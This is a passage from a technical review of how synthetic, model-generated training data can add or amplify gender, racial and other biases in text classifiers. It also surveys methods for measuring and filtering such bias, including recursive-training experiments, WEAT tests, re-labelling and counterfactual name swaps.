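A model can also be trained on generated text and then write new text that is used for further training. The best-known danger is model collapse, in which repeated training on generated data makes a model lose information about rare events. This can worsen bias because small groups appear rarely in the data. Suppose 2% of the nurses a generator writes about are men, and it writes 50 biographies of nurses. The chance that none of the 50 is a man is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If none is, a new generator fitted exactly to those biographies would never write about a male nurse, and neither would generators trained on its output in later rounds. With 1,000 biographies per round, it is practically impossible for men to be missing by chance, but settings that favour typical text can still shrink their share every round.

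Proskurina and colleagues instead looked for growing bias in a model that still seems to work. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from Bias in Bios, in equal numbers for each of 28 professions. The model then wrote a new set of biographies, trained on those, and repeated this for five rounds. In "seeded" runs, it received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so about half of each text was generated. In "few-shot" runs, it wrote the whole biography after seeing three real ones. In "recursive" runs, each round continued training the previous round's model. In "iterative" runs, each round restarted training from an earlier model and took only the data from the latest one.

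The trained model then chose between two professions, such as nurse and physician, for each of about 19,600 real biographies. Proskurina and colleagues took the equal-opportunity gap between men and women for each of the 28 professions, squared the gaps, averaged the squares, and took the square root. This gives a single gap score in percentage points that weights large gaps more heavily. The score was 13.18 after the first training on human-written text, and then changed as follows:

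| Further rounds | Human text only | Seeded, recursive | Few-shot, recursive | Seeded, iterative | Few-shot, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.57 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 11.31 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 12.44 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 12.57 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 |
| 5 | – | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 |

All twenty scores with generated text are higher than every score with human text alone. This is the clearest evidence in the four experiments that generated text, not just further training, increases a gender gap. In the first row, which applies to developers who generate data only once, the score rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points.

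The rows below it are less regular. The few-shot recursive score peaked in the second round and ended almost where it began. By then the model identified 72% of professions correctly, down from 80%, and its gap for attorneys had fallen from 44 points to almost zero. A shrinking gap can mean the classifier is failing, because a model that gives everyone the same answer also treats men and women alike.

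Proskurina and colleagues report one figure per round and no spread over repeated runs, so a change of one or two points between neighbouring rounds may be due to chance. Small classifiers trained on machine output can vary a good deal from run to run. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found that classifiers trained on a language model's labels were less accurate and less stable across runs than those trained on human labels.

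In the seeded recursive run, attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the overall score, the sum of squared gaps. The model chose between "attorney" and "paralegal", and by the fifth round it recognised male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female ones, up from 21 points. It recognised female nurses 43 points more often than male ones, up from 9. The gap for surgeons, which had been 4 points, disappeared. The alternative offered for surgeons was "dentist", another profession in which most of the test biographies are men's, so gender was less useful for telling the two apart. If the alternative had been "nurse", as on the recruiting site, the result could have been very different.

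The seeded runs also help to rule out changes in the numbers of men and women in each profession as the cause of the growing gap. The opening of a real biography usually reveals the person's gender, so those numbers probably changed little from round to round. The generated text that followed the opening, or the way the model came to use that text, must have tied gender more closely to profession.

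### Did fairness fail first?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and they call this "fairness collapse". They rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In the seeded recursive run, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 while the gap score rose. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training data. Text generated by one model is easy for its successor to predict, so the improvement is little evidence of how well the model handles human writing. Perplexity also fell, from 16.07 to 12.01, when the model was trained repeatedly on the same human-written biographies.

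They also used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The score fell from 42.14 to 32.08 in the seeded recursive run. Most of this loss seems to come from training a small model on nothing but biographies, rather than from generated text, because the model trained only on human text scored almost as low after four further rounds (34.57, against 33.82 for the seeded recursive model).

The order in which the MMLU and gap scores changed depended on the run. By the third round of the seeded recursive run, the MMLU score had gone through about two-thirds of its total drop, while the gap score had gone through less than half of its total rise. The few-shot recursive run fits the claim much better, because its gap score peaked in the second round, when the MMLU score had gone through only a fifth of its total drop.

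The few-shot iterative run gives stronger support to a more modest claim, that a model can become more biased without becoming less accurate. Its gap score rose from 13.18 to 18.90, while its accuracy at recognising professions rose slightly, from 80.1% to 81.8%.

Other tests of bias gave different results from the gap score. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of nearly identical sentences and measures how often a model gives the stereotyped one the higher probability. In the seeded recursive run, that share rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round and had fallen to 55.6% by the last. The SoFA score, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped statements about different groups, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 over the same rounds. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) deals with this problem by tracking three measures over repeated rounds: word patterns,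 a numerical representation of meaning, and a classifier trained on the output.

Including human-written data in every round may not prevent the effect. Proskurina and colleagues cite work in which keeping enough human data prevented or lessened model collapse. In a five-round experiment, Li and colleagues drew 3,600 human-written biographies for each round and mixed them with an equal number that a model generated from neutral prompts. Accuracy still fell for both men and women, by no more than about three points, and recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women.

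### A shortcut that generated data barely strengthened

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, mostly did not find the inherited bias they expected. They studied a bias in reasoning rather than a social one. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Classifiers often learn to answer that the second sentence follows whenever all its words occur in the first. This shortcut usually works, but it fails for "The nurse called the surgeon" and "The surgeon called the nurse".

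Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI, a large human-written collection of such pairs, and used it to generate 1.8 million new ones. They trained a classifier first on between zero and 391,722 human-written pairs, varied in six steps, and then on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 generated pairs. They tested it on MultiNLI and on HANS, a test set built to catch models that use shortcuts of this kind. If generated data reinforced the shortcut, accuracy should have risen on MultiNLI and dropped on HANS.

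Of the six starting points, only the classifier with 20,000 human-written pairs clearly lost accuracy on HANS steadily as the generated data increased. The classifier with the most human data also lost accuracy, but not steadily. In most settings, generated pairs were worse for accuracy on HANS than human-written pairs, which either raised it more or lowered it less.

A control experiment shows that the test could have detected a strong bias. Zhang and Pavlick picked generated pairs so that a pair had the label "follows" if and only if it had complete word overlap. Accuracy then fell towards zero on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a classifier does learn the shortcut if the data are skewed enough.

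Their counts explain why the ordinary generated data weren't. Complete overlap was more than twice as common in the generated pairs labelled "follows" as in the human-written ones (3.9% against 1.6%), but it was also about twice as common in the generated pairs with other labels. By the formula for the odds, the effect on a classifier depends on the ratio of the overlap rate among pairs labelled "follows" to the rate among the rest. That ratio was about 18 in the human-written data and about 21 in the generated data. In the worked example with biographies, the corresponding ratio rose much more, from 2.7 to 9.8.

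The generator had also learned from nearly 400,000 human-written examples of this task, and it reproduced their patterns closely. A chat model given only a short prompt has no such examples to learn the real proportions from. Zhang and Pavlick suggest that unfiltered synthetic data would probably not cause significant problems, but they say it is unclear whether their result applies to other biases. The biographies above suggest that it doesn't apply to gender and profession.

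### Machine-scored essays

In the fourth experiment, only the labels were synthetic. North and Ormerod (2025), in *Cyborg Data*, used 25,996 essays by American pupils that people had scored from 1 to 6. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10% of the training essays and used it to score the other 90%. They then trained two much smaller models on the combined human and model scores, and repeated the procedure with 20% human scores, 30%, and so on.

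This saved a lot of human marking. ELECTRA, the smaller of the two models, reached 0.809 for agreement with human markers (1 is perfect), compared with 0.813 when it learned from human scores alone. It reached 0.658 when it learned from only the 10% of human-scored essays, with no machine scores.

The average score in the training data fell, and North and Ormerod report a bias against every group, with a stronger bias against groups that have historically had lower marks. Checking this requires separating severity, which lowers everybody's score, from unequal treatment, which lowers some groups' scores more than others'. The table gives average scores in the training data, with the change from the human scores in brackets.

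| Pupils | All human scores | 20% human scores | 10% human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 3.40 | 3.32 (−0.08) | 3.33 (−0.07) |
| English learners | 2.72 | 2.63 (−0.09) | 2.75 (+0.03) |
| No disability | 3.48 | 3.40 (−0.08) | 3.39 (−0.09) |
| With a disability | 2.84 | 2.74 (−0.10) | 2.82 (−0.02) |
| White | 3.45 | 3.38 (−0.07) | 3.37 (−0.08) |
| Black | 3.16 | 3.06 (−0.10) | 3.11 (−0.05) |
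| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 3.18 | 2.96 (−0.22) | 2.99 (−0.19) |

When 20% of the scores were human, the lower-scoring groups lost slightly more, by one to three hundredths of a point. At 10% the order reversed, and English learners gained. Neither pattern is strong enough to show unequal treatment. The exception is American Indian and Alaskan Native pupils, who lost more than twice as much as any other group in the table. Their average also declined fairly steadily as the machine scored more of the essays. The training data included only 68 of their essays, so this finding is not yet firm, but it is a reason to look at more essays before anyone uses the scores.

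Average scores fell further when Llama scored a larger share of the essays. North and Ormerod think Llama became stricter when it had fewer examples to learn from, but a simpler explanation is that it scored more essays. Boys' average scores, for example, fell by 0.01 when Llama scored 10% of the essays, by 0.05 when it scored half and by 0.07 when it scored 90%. Dividing each fall by Llama's share of the essays gives about a tenth of a point per essay, so Llama was about equally strict throughout.

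These are also the scores in the training data, not the scores the small models gave, and the two can differ. When 10% of its scores came from humans, the training data averaged lower than the human marks, yet ModernBERT, the larger of the two small models, scored the test essays too high on average. North and Ormerod don't report the small models' scores by group, so the experiment doesn't show whether those models treated any group worse.

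A developer can correct severity by adding a constant to every score, and North and Ormerod suggest something similar. To correct unequal treatment, the developer has to know which groups it affects. Other work on machine labels suggests that such treatment is likely for at least one kind of writing. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations and found that all of them rated text in African-American English lower. It also warns that the usual check, comparing a small sample of machine labels with human ones, would probably miss this. *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* trains classifiers on labels from GPT-4 and Llama-3 for seven hate-speech datasets, and compares the classifiers on tweets in African-American and Standard American English.

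### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The gap between the generator's proportions and the real ones seems to explain more of the disagreement than the share of synthetic data does. In the experiment with Llama, accuracy for women fell when only 5% of the data was synthetic, while Zhang and Pavlick saw little reinforcement of bias after a full training stage on generated pairs alone. The gap was small where the generator had learned from a large collection of human-written examples for the same task, and larger where it had little more than the name of a profession.

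A classifier is also more likely to inherit bias when the other evidence is weak. In the worked example, the first women the classifier misjudged were those whose biographies said least about their work. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* similarly reports that classifiers trained on generated table rows were especially vulnerable to bias from the prompt on complex tasks such as COMPAS, which uses data on criminal defendants in the United States. The suggested reason is that no small set of columns determines the answer in such tasks, so a classifier readily uses a false connection with a person's group. Telling a nurse from a physician by a short biography is presumably closer to this than telling sports news from business news.

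A developer can also change how the training examples are generated. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained hate-speech detectors on generated examples and varied which groups the examples covered and how many language models wrote them. Covering more groups and using several generators each improved the detectors beyond what adding more data did. For groups whose abuse the detectors often missed, training on examples about all groups worked better than training on examples about that group alone. These results concern how well the detectors work, not how much bias they inherit. But if generators err in opposite directions, as Llama and GPT-4o-mini did over salaries, combining their examples might partly cancel out the errors. None of these experiments tried this with biographies.

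## Checking a generated dataset and the classifier trained on it

Neither the stereotype of a profession nor the way a company tuned its generator reliably predicts the direction of a generated dataset's bias, so the developer has to measure it. Before training, the developer can count groups, places and styles in each category, compare the words that go with each group, and have people re-label a sample. After training, the developer can measure the classifier's equal-opportunity gap on human-written biographies and swap names or pronouns to see whether its predictions change. A fault found before training takes only some new prompts to fix, but only the later checks show whether the classifier learned it.

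### Counting within each category

The developer has to tag each biography with a gender before counting the women among the generated surgeons. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) describes doing this by matching pronouns, looking names up in a list or finding explicit role words, and recording the source and confidence of each tag. Such rules depend on the language. The Hindi pronoun *vah*, for example, means both "he" and "she". Some biographies won't reveal a gender and need their own tag, because dropping them changes the percentages.

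Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated surgeons are women. The share is 10%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points either way. Women are 30% of the surgeons in the reference set, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. With 5 women among 50 surgeons the share is the same, but the margin is about 8 points. That still rules out 30%, but the developer couldn't tell a generator that writes 10% women from one that writes 17%.

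The formula gives a misleading margin of zero when the count is zero. A common substitute uses 3/n as the upper limit. If none of 50 generated nurses is a man, the generator's underlying share of men could still be as high as 6%, and the limit drops to about 0.3% if there are none in 1,000.

A developer who tags all 1,000 biographies knows the dataset's share exactly. The margin of error then applies to what the generator would produce in another batch. The reference set has a margin too, about 6 points if its 30% comes from 200 real surgeons. These margins assume that the texts are independent, so they are too narrow if the generator keeps writing nearly the same biography.

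Style is harder to count than gender, but the developer can measure how similar the texts are to each other. Yu and colleagues did this for ChatGPT's imitations of *New York Times* stories and Reddit posts, using a score that is higher for more similar texts. Pairs of news stories on the same topic averaged 0.36 if they were real and 0.57 if they were generated. For Reddit posts, the averages were 0.26 for real pairs and 0.82 for generated ones. A developer who computed only the overall average for the news stories would have missed the repetition. Across all pairs, the real and generated scores were almost the same (0.12 and 0.14), because most pairs come from different topics.

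A count finds only the differences somebody decided to look for. It also doesn't show how the texts portray the people in them.

### What more detailed prompts changed

Yu and colleagues used such a count in 2023 to find regional bias in ChatGPT's news stories. Their tagging classifier was trained to recognize only six continents. To check it, they labelled 100 texts from each dataset by hand, with "unknown" as an extra option. The classifier agreed with them on 96% of the real stories but only 82% of the stories generated from the plain prompt, many of which named no location. The 68% they reported for North America is therefore approximate, though an error of that size wouldn't explain the near-absence of Africa.

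They then wrote more detailed prompts. ChatGPT suggested story attributes to specify and possible values for each, and people selected from the suggestions. Each new prompt specified a random combination of values, such as a short opinion piece about defence spending, set in Asia. In a hand check of 100 stories, 96% had the requested location. The stories were now spread fairly evenly across the continents.

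Classifiers trained on these stories were also more accurate on real ones, scoring 81.3% compared with 75.5% for the plain prompt. Classifiers trained on real data scored 83.8%. In three other tasks, on product reviews and forum posts, accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points. The detailed prompts matched the accuracy of the plain ones with 5% of the spending on queries.

Better regional balance probably wasn't the main reason accuracy rose. The real newspaper also writes mostly about North America, so the new prompts made the locations less like the real ones overall. All the attributes changed together, and the reported results don't include accuracy by region, so it is unclear whether the classifier improved on stories about Africa. The vocabulary also grew by only about 800 words.

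For biographies, the developer could similarly name the subject's gender in each prompt, in whatever proportions they want. This corrects the gender ratio but doesn't ensure that the generator writes about female surgeons the way human writers do.

### Which reference to use

Real data can be skewed too, so a group's share in the reference set isn't necessarily the share it should have in the generated data. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the Bias in Bios test data and 18% of those in the US Census figures that Menz and colleagues used. If women were 16% of the surgeons in a generated dataset, their share would be too high compared with the first figure and too low compared with the second.

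If the aim is to predict professions as accurately as possible, the best reference is a sample of the biographies the classifier will handle. For a recruiting site, these are the biographies of its own users rather than of surgeons in general. A classifier trained on them learns the true proportions, so by the earlier formula its probabilities will be right on average.

Training data with accurate proportions can still put a minority at a disadvantage. In the earlier example, 100 women have biographies that favour surgeon by only 2 to 1, and 43 of them are surgeons. A classifier fitted to the real data misses all 43. A classifier that ignores gender classifies all 100 women as surgeons, so it makes 57 mistakes instead of 43 but finds every surgeon.

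A developer who prefers the second result should aim for the same share of women in both professions. The share doesn't have to be 50%, because gender cancels out of the odds whenever the two shares are equal. Choosing between the results means deciding which mistakes are worse, and the developer can't settle that by consulting a reference set. Comparing the generated data with real data is still useful, because it separates the skew the generator added from the skew that was already there.

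### Comparing words and traits

A dataset can contain the right number of female surgeons and still describe them differently from male ones. A count by gender would not reveal, for example, that all 300 female surgeons in a dataset operated on children. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites research in which language models portrayed demographic groups inaccurately and made their members too alike.

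One established way to look for such patterns is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. A program first learns a list of numbers for each word from the text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The developer then picks two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w,

s(w) = (average similarity of w to the words in A) − (average similarity of w to the words in B).

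The effect size is the average of s over X minus its average over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the target words. It lies between about −2 and 2, and zero means no difference. In a test of religious bias, X might contain "mosque", Y "temple", A "violent" and B "peaceful". A positive effect size then means the text uses words about Islam more like the negative words.

Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, applied this test to Hindi text from a collection of 540 billion generated tokens in ten Indian languages. They intended the collection for training language models, not classifiers, but the test works the same way. They had generated the text from web pages, so they could compare it with its source. The table also gives the raw score, which is the difference between the sums of s over the two sets of words, not divided by the standard deviation.

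| Association tested | Effect size: source | Effect size: generated | Raw score: source | Raw score: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam with negative words, compared with Hinduism | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 0.93 |
| Marginalised castes with unpleasant words, compared with upper castes | 1.11 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Dark skin with negative words, compared with fair skin | 1.46 | 1.29 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

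All three effect sizes fell, and Manoj and colleagues conclude that the generated text is less biased than its source. The raw scores support this for caste and religion. For skin colour, the raw score barely changed, so the effect size fell mainly because the scores of individual words varied more.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Manoj and colleagues measured religious bias in generated Hindi textbook passages two other times and got 1.30 and 1.34 instead of 1.14. All three are below the source's 1.43, two of them only slightly, so a generated dataset can evidently be less biased than its source and still strongly biased. Text style made a larger difference, with religious bias ranging from 0.67 in texts written in the voice of an invented person to 1.73 in how-to guides.

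WEAT can reveal associations that are spread thinly over many texts, but only for words on its lists. The Hindi gender lists included *vah* under both "male" and "female", so it cancels out. WEAT also needs a lot of text. Manoj and colleagues used a million samples for each style, and 2,000 short biographies would probably give unstable results.

For a small dataset, the developer can instead compare how often each word appears in women's and men's biographies within the same profession, and do the same in the reference set. With 5,000 words and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 250 would show a significant difference by chance even if the generator wrote about men and women the same way. Using a stricter threshold, or checking the findings on a second batch of text, removes most of these false alarms.

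### A narrow vocabulary of insults

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, examined the words in generated text to find the cause of a drop in performance. They used five language models, altered not to refuse, to rewrite inoffensive sentences as toxic ones. They then trained another model to turn the toxic versions back into neutral text, and tested it on toxic sentences written by people. Their task was rewriting, but an abuse classifier also has to recognise the insults people use.

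Pletenev and colleagues found that models trained on generated insults always did worse than those trained on human-written ones. On a combined score for neutrality, preserved meaning and fluency, training on human-written data gave 0.481, and the worst result with generated data was 0.322. They describe the drop as up to 30%, though these two scores give 33%. They attribute it to the narrow vocabulary of the generated data. The human-written data contained 390 different insults, and the generated datasets contained between 293 and 386. One swear word appeared 15,413 times in the data generated by Qwen3-32B, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

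Vocabulary probably explains only part of the drop. The neutral sentences came from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic texts paired with neutral versions, and from negative film reviews. Scores with the ParaDetox sentences were only 0.022 to 0.053 below the human baseline, and all the large losses came from the reviews. Yet for every generator, the rewritten reviews contained more distinct insults than the rewritten ParaDetox sentences. Pletenev and colleagues note that adding insults to a text that is already negative often distorts its meaning, which would explain these losses better than vocabulary does.

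The number of insults was also a poor predictor of model performance among the ParaDetox datasets. The dataset with the fewest (293) produced a better model than one with 342. A developer should therefore treat a small vocabulary as a warning, but not use it to predict performance.

Generated abuse doesn't have to be this repetitive. *PersonaHate* used eight generators and 2,285 descriptions of imaginary speakers to produce varied examples. A small classifier trained on them reached an average F1 of 77.5% across four benchmarks, three of them human-written. (F1 combines the share of true cases the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct.) The classifier beat OpenAI's moderation service on two of the four benchmarks.

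### Re-labelling a sample, split by group

Counts and word comparisons don't test whether the labels are correct. The developer can check the labels by asking people to label some of the generated texts without telling them which category the prompt requested.

When one group is much smaller than the other, checking equal numbers from each makes a difference in their label error rates easier to detect. Suppose 90% of the generated surgeons are men, and the label is wrong for 5% of the men and 15% of the women. A random sample of 200 would contain about 180 men and 20 women, giving a margin of error of about 16 points on the difference, too large to detect the 10-point gap. With 100 men and 100 women, the margin is about 8 points, just small enough to detect it. To estimate the error rate of the whole dataset from this balanced sample, the developer has to weight the two groups by their shares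 of the dataset.

Using a second language model instead of people to check the labels is cheap but risky. Through manual checks, Lu and Smith found that a language model used for labelling and a classifier trained on its labels both did worse on rare categories. A checker with the same weakness could approve the labels that need correcting. People also have stereotypes, and someone who reads an ambiguous biography may lean towards "nurse" because the subject is a woman. Hiding names and pronouns in some of the texts would show how much this affects the labels.

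Re-labelling also helps find texts that don't belong in the dataset. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), some models wrote stereotyped or excessively aggressive messages when asked for examples of cyberbullying, while others refused. If software stores a refusal under the label "abusive", the classifier learns to label polite apologies as abusive. The survey recommends breaking errors down by category and recording missed and false detections separately.

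Re-labelling can't reveal a skew in the texts themselves, though. The 980 biographies of female nurses in the worked example would all pass.

### Measuring the gap on human-written text

After training, the developer can measure the equal-opportunity gap on human-written biographies. The gap includes the effects of skewed counts, wrong labels, associations in the classifier's pre-trained weights and anything else that affects the result, but it doesn't separate them. To identify the cause, the developer still needs a classifier trained on human-written data for comparison.

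The test needs many biographies to measure a gap precisely. In the Bias in Bios experiment, the gap between male and female surgeons was 16.5 points. With 100 men and 100 women, the margin of error on that gap would be about 13 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 700 men and 700 women. Few surgeons in that test data were women, so the developer would have to collect about 4,800 surgeons' biographies to find 700 women.

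The recognition rates for men and women should appear next to the gap between them, since a classifier that does poorly for both can also have a small gap. The gap also covers only people who truly belong to the category, so it wouldn't show, for instance, that the classifier mistakes female nurses for surgeons less often than it does male nurses.

*PersonaHate* reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, detected 85.1% of hate speech about religion but 73.0% of hate speech about sexuality. A language model wrote the test texts, so the gap on real messages could be quite different.

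### Why a test set from the same generator hides the fault

A test set of 2,000 more generated biographies would have the same skew as the training data, so a classifier that had learned the skew would look accurate on it.

A classifier fitted to the generated data in the worked example labels a woman a nurse even when her biography, gender aside, favours surgeon by 4 to 1. In a generated test set, 71% of women with such biographies are nurses, so the classifier's accuracy on them is 71%. Among real women with such biographies, only 40% are nurses, so its accuracy would be 40%.

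The equal-opportunity gap is harder to hide because it compares surgeons only with other surgeons, however few of them are women. But if a generated test set has only 20 male nurses, their recognition rate has a margin of error of about 22 points, and if it has none, the rate can't be measured. The gap will also be misleading if the generated examples of women are easier to classify than real ones.

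In *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), generated texts formed a compact cluster, while human-written ones were more varied. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had language models write new versions of two reading tests. The questions were often valid, but they were easier for language models than the ones people had written.

Testing a classifier on human-written data can make the weakness of a generated training set obvious. Birkenmaier, Roth and Sen (2024), in *From Measurement Instruments to Data*, trained classifiers to recognise sexist posts and political topics, replacing a growing share of the human-written training examples with generated ones. The table gives the best F1 on human-written test data for each synthetic share.

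| Synthetic share | Sexist posts | Political topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.52 |

For the first task, the generated data contained only sexist posts, so the classifier may have learned to tell machine writing from human writing. That would not help on the test set, where people wrote every post. If the same generator had written the sexist posts in the test set, this shortcut could have produced an excellent score.

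Scores can also differ widely between generated and human-written tests of the same skill. In *PersonaHate*, Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 85.3% on a generated benchmark and 55.5% on a human-written one. Part of that difference arises because the human-written benchmark's labels rate severity on a scale, which researchers have to convert to yes or no. The generated benchmark also wasn't easier for every detector, since two of the three others did best on a human-written test.

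Using a different model to generate the test set removes some of the problem. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites a finding that smaller language models are biased towards data they generated themselves, while larger ones are not. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found that generated queries and labels can also bias comparisons between search systems. But a second generator wouldn't expose a skew it shares with the first, and such shared skews are common. In one case, three of four models wrote practically no male nurses. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) similarly warns that a fairness audit that uses language models in place of survey respondents can certify a system as free of bias when the audit data have demographic effects of their own.

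### Swapping names and pronouns

For the last check, the developer changes the name and "she" to "he" in human-written biographies and counts how often the classifier's prediction changes. This check needs no labels, so the developer can run it on many more texts than the previous test.

Swapping the gender in a biography changes the prediction if the biography falls between the classifier's thresholds for men and women. In the worked example, that range lies between 45 to 1 for nurse and 9.8 to 1 for surgeon with generated data, but only between 3.5 to 1 for nurse and 2.7 to 1 for surgeon with real data. Some predictions change even with accurate data, so the developer should measure how many more change than with a classifier trained on human-written text. The developer should also count changes from surgeon to nurse separately from changes from nurse to surgeon. If all the predictions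 that change when "he" becomes "she" go from surgeon to nurse, the classifier is biased, but equal numbers in both directions may only mean that it is unstable. Swapping one woman's name for another's shows how much instability to expect.

Swapping only names and pronouns leaves other clues to gender in place, so a classifier that relies on words such as "husband" may still pass the test. The swap can also change more than gender. A new name may suggest a different age or ethnicity, and changing "her husband" to "his husband" changes the person's implied sexual orientation.

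Having a language model rewrite the whole biography avoids awkward sentences but can introduce unintended differences. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), about testing software that ranks job applicants, notes that a model writing both versions of a résumé may accidentally make one person seem better qualified. Auditors would then mistake a difference between the résumés for bias in the ranking software. The paper also recommends that any language model used for scoring come from a different family than the one that wrote the texts. Dialect can't be changed by swapping a single word, and a rewritten text may also differ in tone or content, so the developer has to rely mainly on labelled examples written by people who use the dialect.

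## Discarding generated samples and what it leaves behind

A developer who finds mislabelled, repetitive or offensive biographies in a generated dataset will usually want to discard them. Rejecting individual texts before training changes what the classifier learns. Deleting the whole dataset after training doesn't change the classifier, but it can prevent leaks, for instance of private details that the generated texts repeat from real examples in the prompt. However, if users later find that the classifier misses female surgeons, the developer can no longer look for the cause in the deleted data. Keeping the dataset but not releasing it avoids this problem. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) released two trained models but withheld the training sets, because readers could have recovered the underlying dialect material from the synthetic examples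 alone.

### Format, duplicates and probability

The simplest rules for discarding samples concern their form. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write sentence pairs for the task that Zhang and Pavlick studied, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They automatically discarded a pair if the two sentences were identical apart from punctuation and capitals, if the pair copied an example from the prompt or repeated wording from the instructions, or if either sentence had fewer than five characters.

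Even rules like these can affect some groups more than others. When Manoj and colleagues checked whether their generated texts kept to one language, more than 10% of the Hindi and Gujarati texts failed, compared with an average of 7.6% across languages. Malayalam texts failed unusually often for repetition and incoherence. A dataset with equal numbers of texts in each language would therefore become unequal after filtering.

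Another rule uses the generator's own probabilities. SuperGen, the method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, gives each text the score

r = (1/n) Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens. Without the division by n, short texts would have an advantage. To get N texts per category, the developer generates many more, such as 10N, and keeps the N with the highest scores. When Meng and colleagues picked the same number of texts at random instead, the average over seven language tasks fell from 69.4 to 65.1.

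The loss varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 63.9% on deciding whether a sentence answers a question, but only from 92.8% to 91.3% on sentiment. Meng and colleagues note that the generated film reviews almost always had the requested sentiment, while sentence pairs in harder tasks sometimes had the wrong label. The score therefore seems to help mainly by removing mislabelled texts, so it would help less with a generator that rarely mislabels anything.

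Selecting probable texts also favors typical ones, as sampling at a low temperature does. Suppose a generator gives "he" a probability of 0.02 in a nurse's biography and "she" 0.98. Choosing "he" lowers the sum of log probabilities by log(0.98/0.02) = 3.9, or 0.039 per token in a biography of 100 tokens. Later uses of "he" lower the sum very little, because the first one makes them predictable. If the average log probabilities per token otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, keeping the top 10% of biographies keeps only about 7% of the men's. The share of men falls from 2% to 1.4%. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes the same trade-off in web text, where both noise and valuable minority data are often found among the outliers. In its experiments, filtering a mostly English collection removed the small portion of programming code.

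Liu and colleagues used almost the opposite rule. Using a classifier trained on human-written pairs, they kept the half of the generated pairs on which its predictions had varied most during its training. Classifiers tend to learn exceptions to a shortcut late, so texts with varying predictions may be the ones that contradict the shortcut. Biographies of female surgeons would be likely examples.

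A classifier trained on the finished WANLI dataset did 11% better on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts, than one trained on the human-written MultiNLI, which is four times as large. Liu and colleagues could not afford to test each step separately, so it isn't clear how much the selection rule contributed. WANLI also had new correlations between labels and certain single words, including "second" and "was", which may come from GPT-3.

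### Agreement with a classifier

An agreement filter is a classifier trained on whatever human-written data the developer has. The developer runs it on every generated text and discards the text if the predicted category differs from the requested one.

Meyer, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2022), in *MS@IW at SemEval-2022 Task 4*, filtered generated texts for a competition on detecting condescending language about vulnerable groups. Only 993 of their 10,469 news paragraphs were condescending. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on those and another on the rest, and generated about 24,000 texts with each. The filter kept 39% of the texts meant to be condescending and 85.5% of the others.

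A classifier trained on the real paragraphs and the filtered texts reached an F1 of 50.62% for condescending language, compared with 42.28% when the texts were unfiltered. The filter improved the result even though it was a poor classifier, since only 27% of the real test paragraphs it labelled condescending actually were. It did not check quality, and some of the texts it kept were incoherent.

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz, two of the same researchers, later applied a stricter filter to six datasets in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets* (2024). They generated at least 40,000 texts per category, again with GPT-3, and discarded any text that the filter assigned to a different category from the one requested or classified with a confidence below 0.7.

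| Dataset | Toxic texts kept | Non-toxic texts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (hate speech) | 4% | 96% |
| GermEval (toxic German comments) | 13% | 86% |
| Founta (hate speech) | 13% | 99% |
| PCL (condescending language) | 23% | 97% |
| HatEval (hate speech) | 55% | 94% |
| Stormfront (hate speech) | 57% | 95% |

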